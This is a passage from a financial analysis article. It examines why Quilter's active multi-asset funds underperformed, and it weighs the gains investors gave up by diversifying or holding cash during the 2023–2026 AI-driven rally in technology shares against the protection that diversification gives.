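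Light holdings of technology shares may have contributed to the underperformance, since Brookes said in April that Quilter had been underweight in American shares for a couple of years. But they do not explain all the results in the assessment. Quilter also gave red flags to 17 funds that outside managers run for its WealthSelect portfolios, and it flagged the performance of funds investing in Asia, Europe and precious metals. Owning few technology shares would not explain why a precious metals fund trails other precious metals funds.

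Diversification alone is not a convincing explanation either. Cirilium also has a passive range, which uses index-tracking funds and was the only multi-asset range to pass every part of the assessment. A January factsheet from Quilter Investors (2026) describes one of these passive funds as "broadly diversified across asset classes" and names the same three managers.

Quilter removed fixed volatility targets, which limit how much a fund's value should swing, so that the funds would not have to sell shares during the market dips of March 2026. Such targets can hurt returns. For example, a fund that holds 60% in shares in calm conditions might have to cut this to 45% when prices swing more. If shares then rebound by 10%, the fund gains 4.5% from them instead of 6%. But the passive fund had a volatility target too, so the rule probably does not explain the whole difference between the ranges.

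The choice of active funds and their higher fees are therefore plausible causes. Technology could still have contributed through that choice, because a fund that tracks an American index holds the largest technology companies at their full index weight, while an active manager may hold less of them.

### The gains given up

Investors who reduced their holdings of shares early gave up large gains for safety. The MSCI World Index returned 22.8% a year in the three years to 30 October 2026, enough to turn $10,000 into about $18,500. The table compares this with cash earning an assumed 5% a year, and with a portfolio that began with 60% in the index and 40% in cash. The last column shows what each would be worth if the index then halved.

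| Initial $10,000 | Value in October 2026 | Value if the index then halves |
|---|---|---|
| All in world shares | $18,500 | $9,300 |
| 60% shares, 40% cash | $15,700 | $10,200 |
| All in cash | $11,600 | $11,600 |

The index would have to fall by about 37% before someone who had spent those three years in cash caught up.

Savers outside the United States gave up less, because the dollar weakened. The All Country World Index returned 22.9% in dollars in 2025, but the tracker fund listed by justETF returned 8.2% in euros. A world fund also has a large exposure to the dollar, so a European or British saver could lose money through the exchange rate even if American shares held their value.

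Spreading money more evenly within the share market was expensive too. St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, calculates in *The AI concentration risk nobody wants to discuss* that the Magnificent Seven had risen by more than 260% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while the average S&P 500 share had gained 35%. St. Aubin uses the gap as a warning, but it also explains why clients lose patience with managers who hold less of the Seven.

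Professional managers have found the same trade-off. XPS's *Fiduciary Manager Review 2026* (2026) compares firms that run pension schemes' investments for trustees. Only one of their growth portfolios beat global shares over the year. Most of these portfolios hold other assets to reduce risk, so trailing in a strong year is to be expected. A weak year would be a fairer test of whether the protection was worth the lower returns.

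In *7IM's Ben Kumar*, Kumar (2026), head of strategy at the British wealth manager 7IM, argued on 4 December that the AI shakeout in the last quarter of the year had tested and vindicated "the discomfort of diversification". He said people had spent most of 2026 waiting for something to go wrong, but nobody foresaw the form it took. He concluded that investors should build portfolios on the assumption that nobody knows when the dominant market story will change.

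The events of the autumn support Kumar's point about surprise. Warnings about a bubble had focused on debt, demand and share prices, and few people had expected Nvidia's chief executive to lose his job. The returns are weaker evidence, because the shakeout had cost an investor who held the whole market very little. In euros, the world tracker fund gained 0.4% in the three months to the end of November and was still up 15.5% for the year.

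Kumar's argument also counts against leaving the market early, because an investor who sells everything has to know roughly when the boom will end. By October, the mixed portfolio in the table had missed about $2,800 of gains, compared with $6,900 for cash. If the index halved, the mixed portfolio would lose $5,600 and the all-share portfolio would lose $9,300.

7IM and Copia Capital have the same commercial interest in diversification as Quilter, and Copia's portfolio manager made a similar case (Warne, 2026). Their advice is also hard to prove wrong afterwards, because if AI shares fall, diversification has worked, and if they rise, the manager can reply that nobody could have known. An adviser can make the advice easier to judge by telling clients in advance how far their portfolio is likely to trail a world index in a good year and how much of a fall it should avoid in a bad one.
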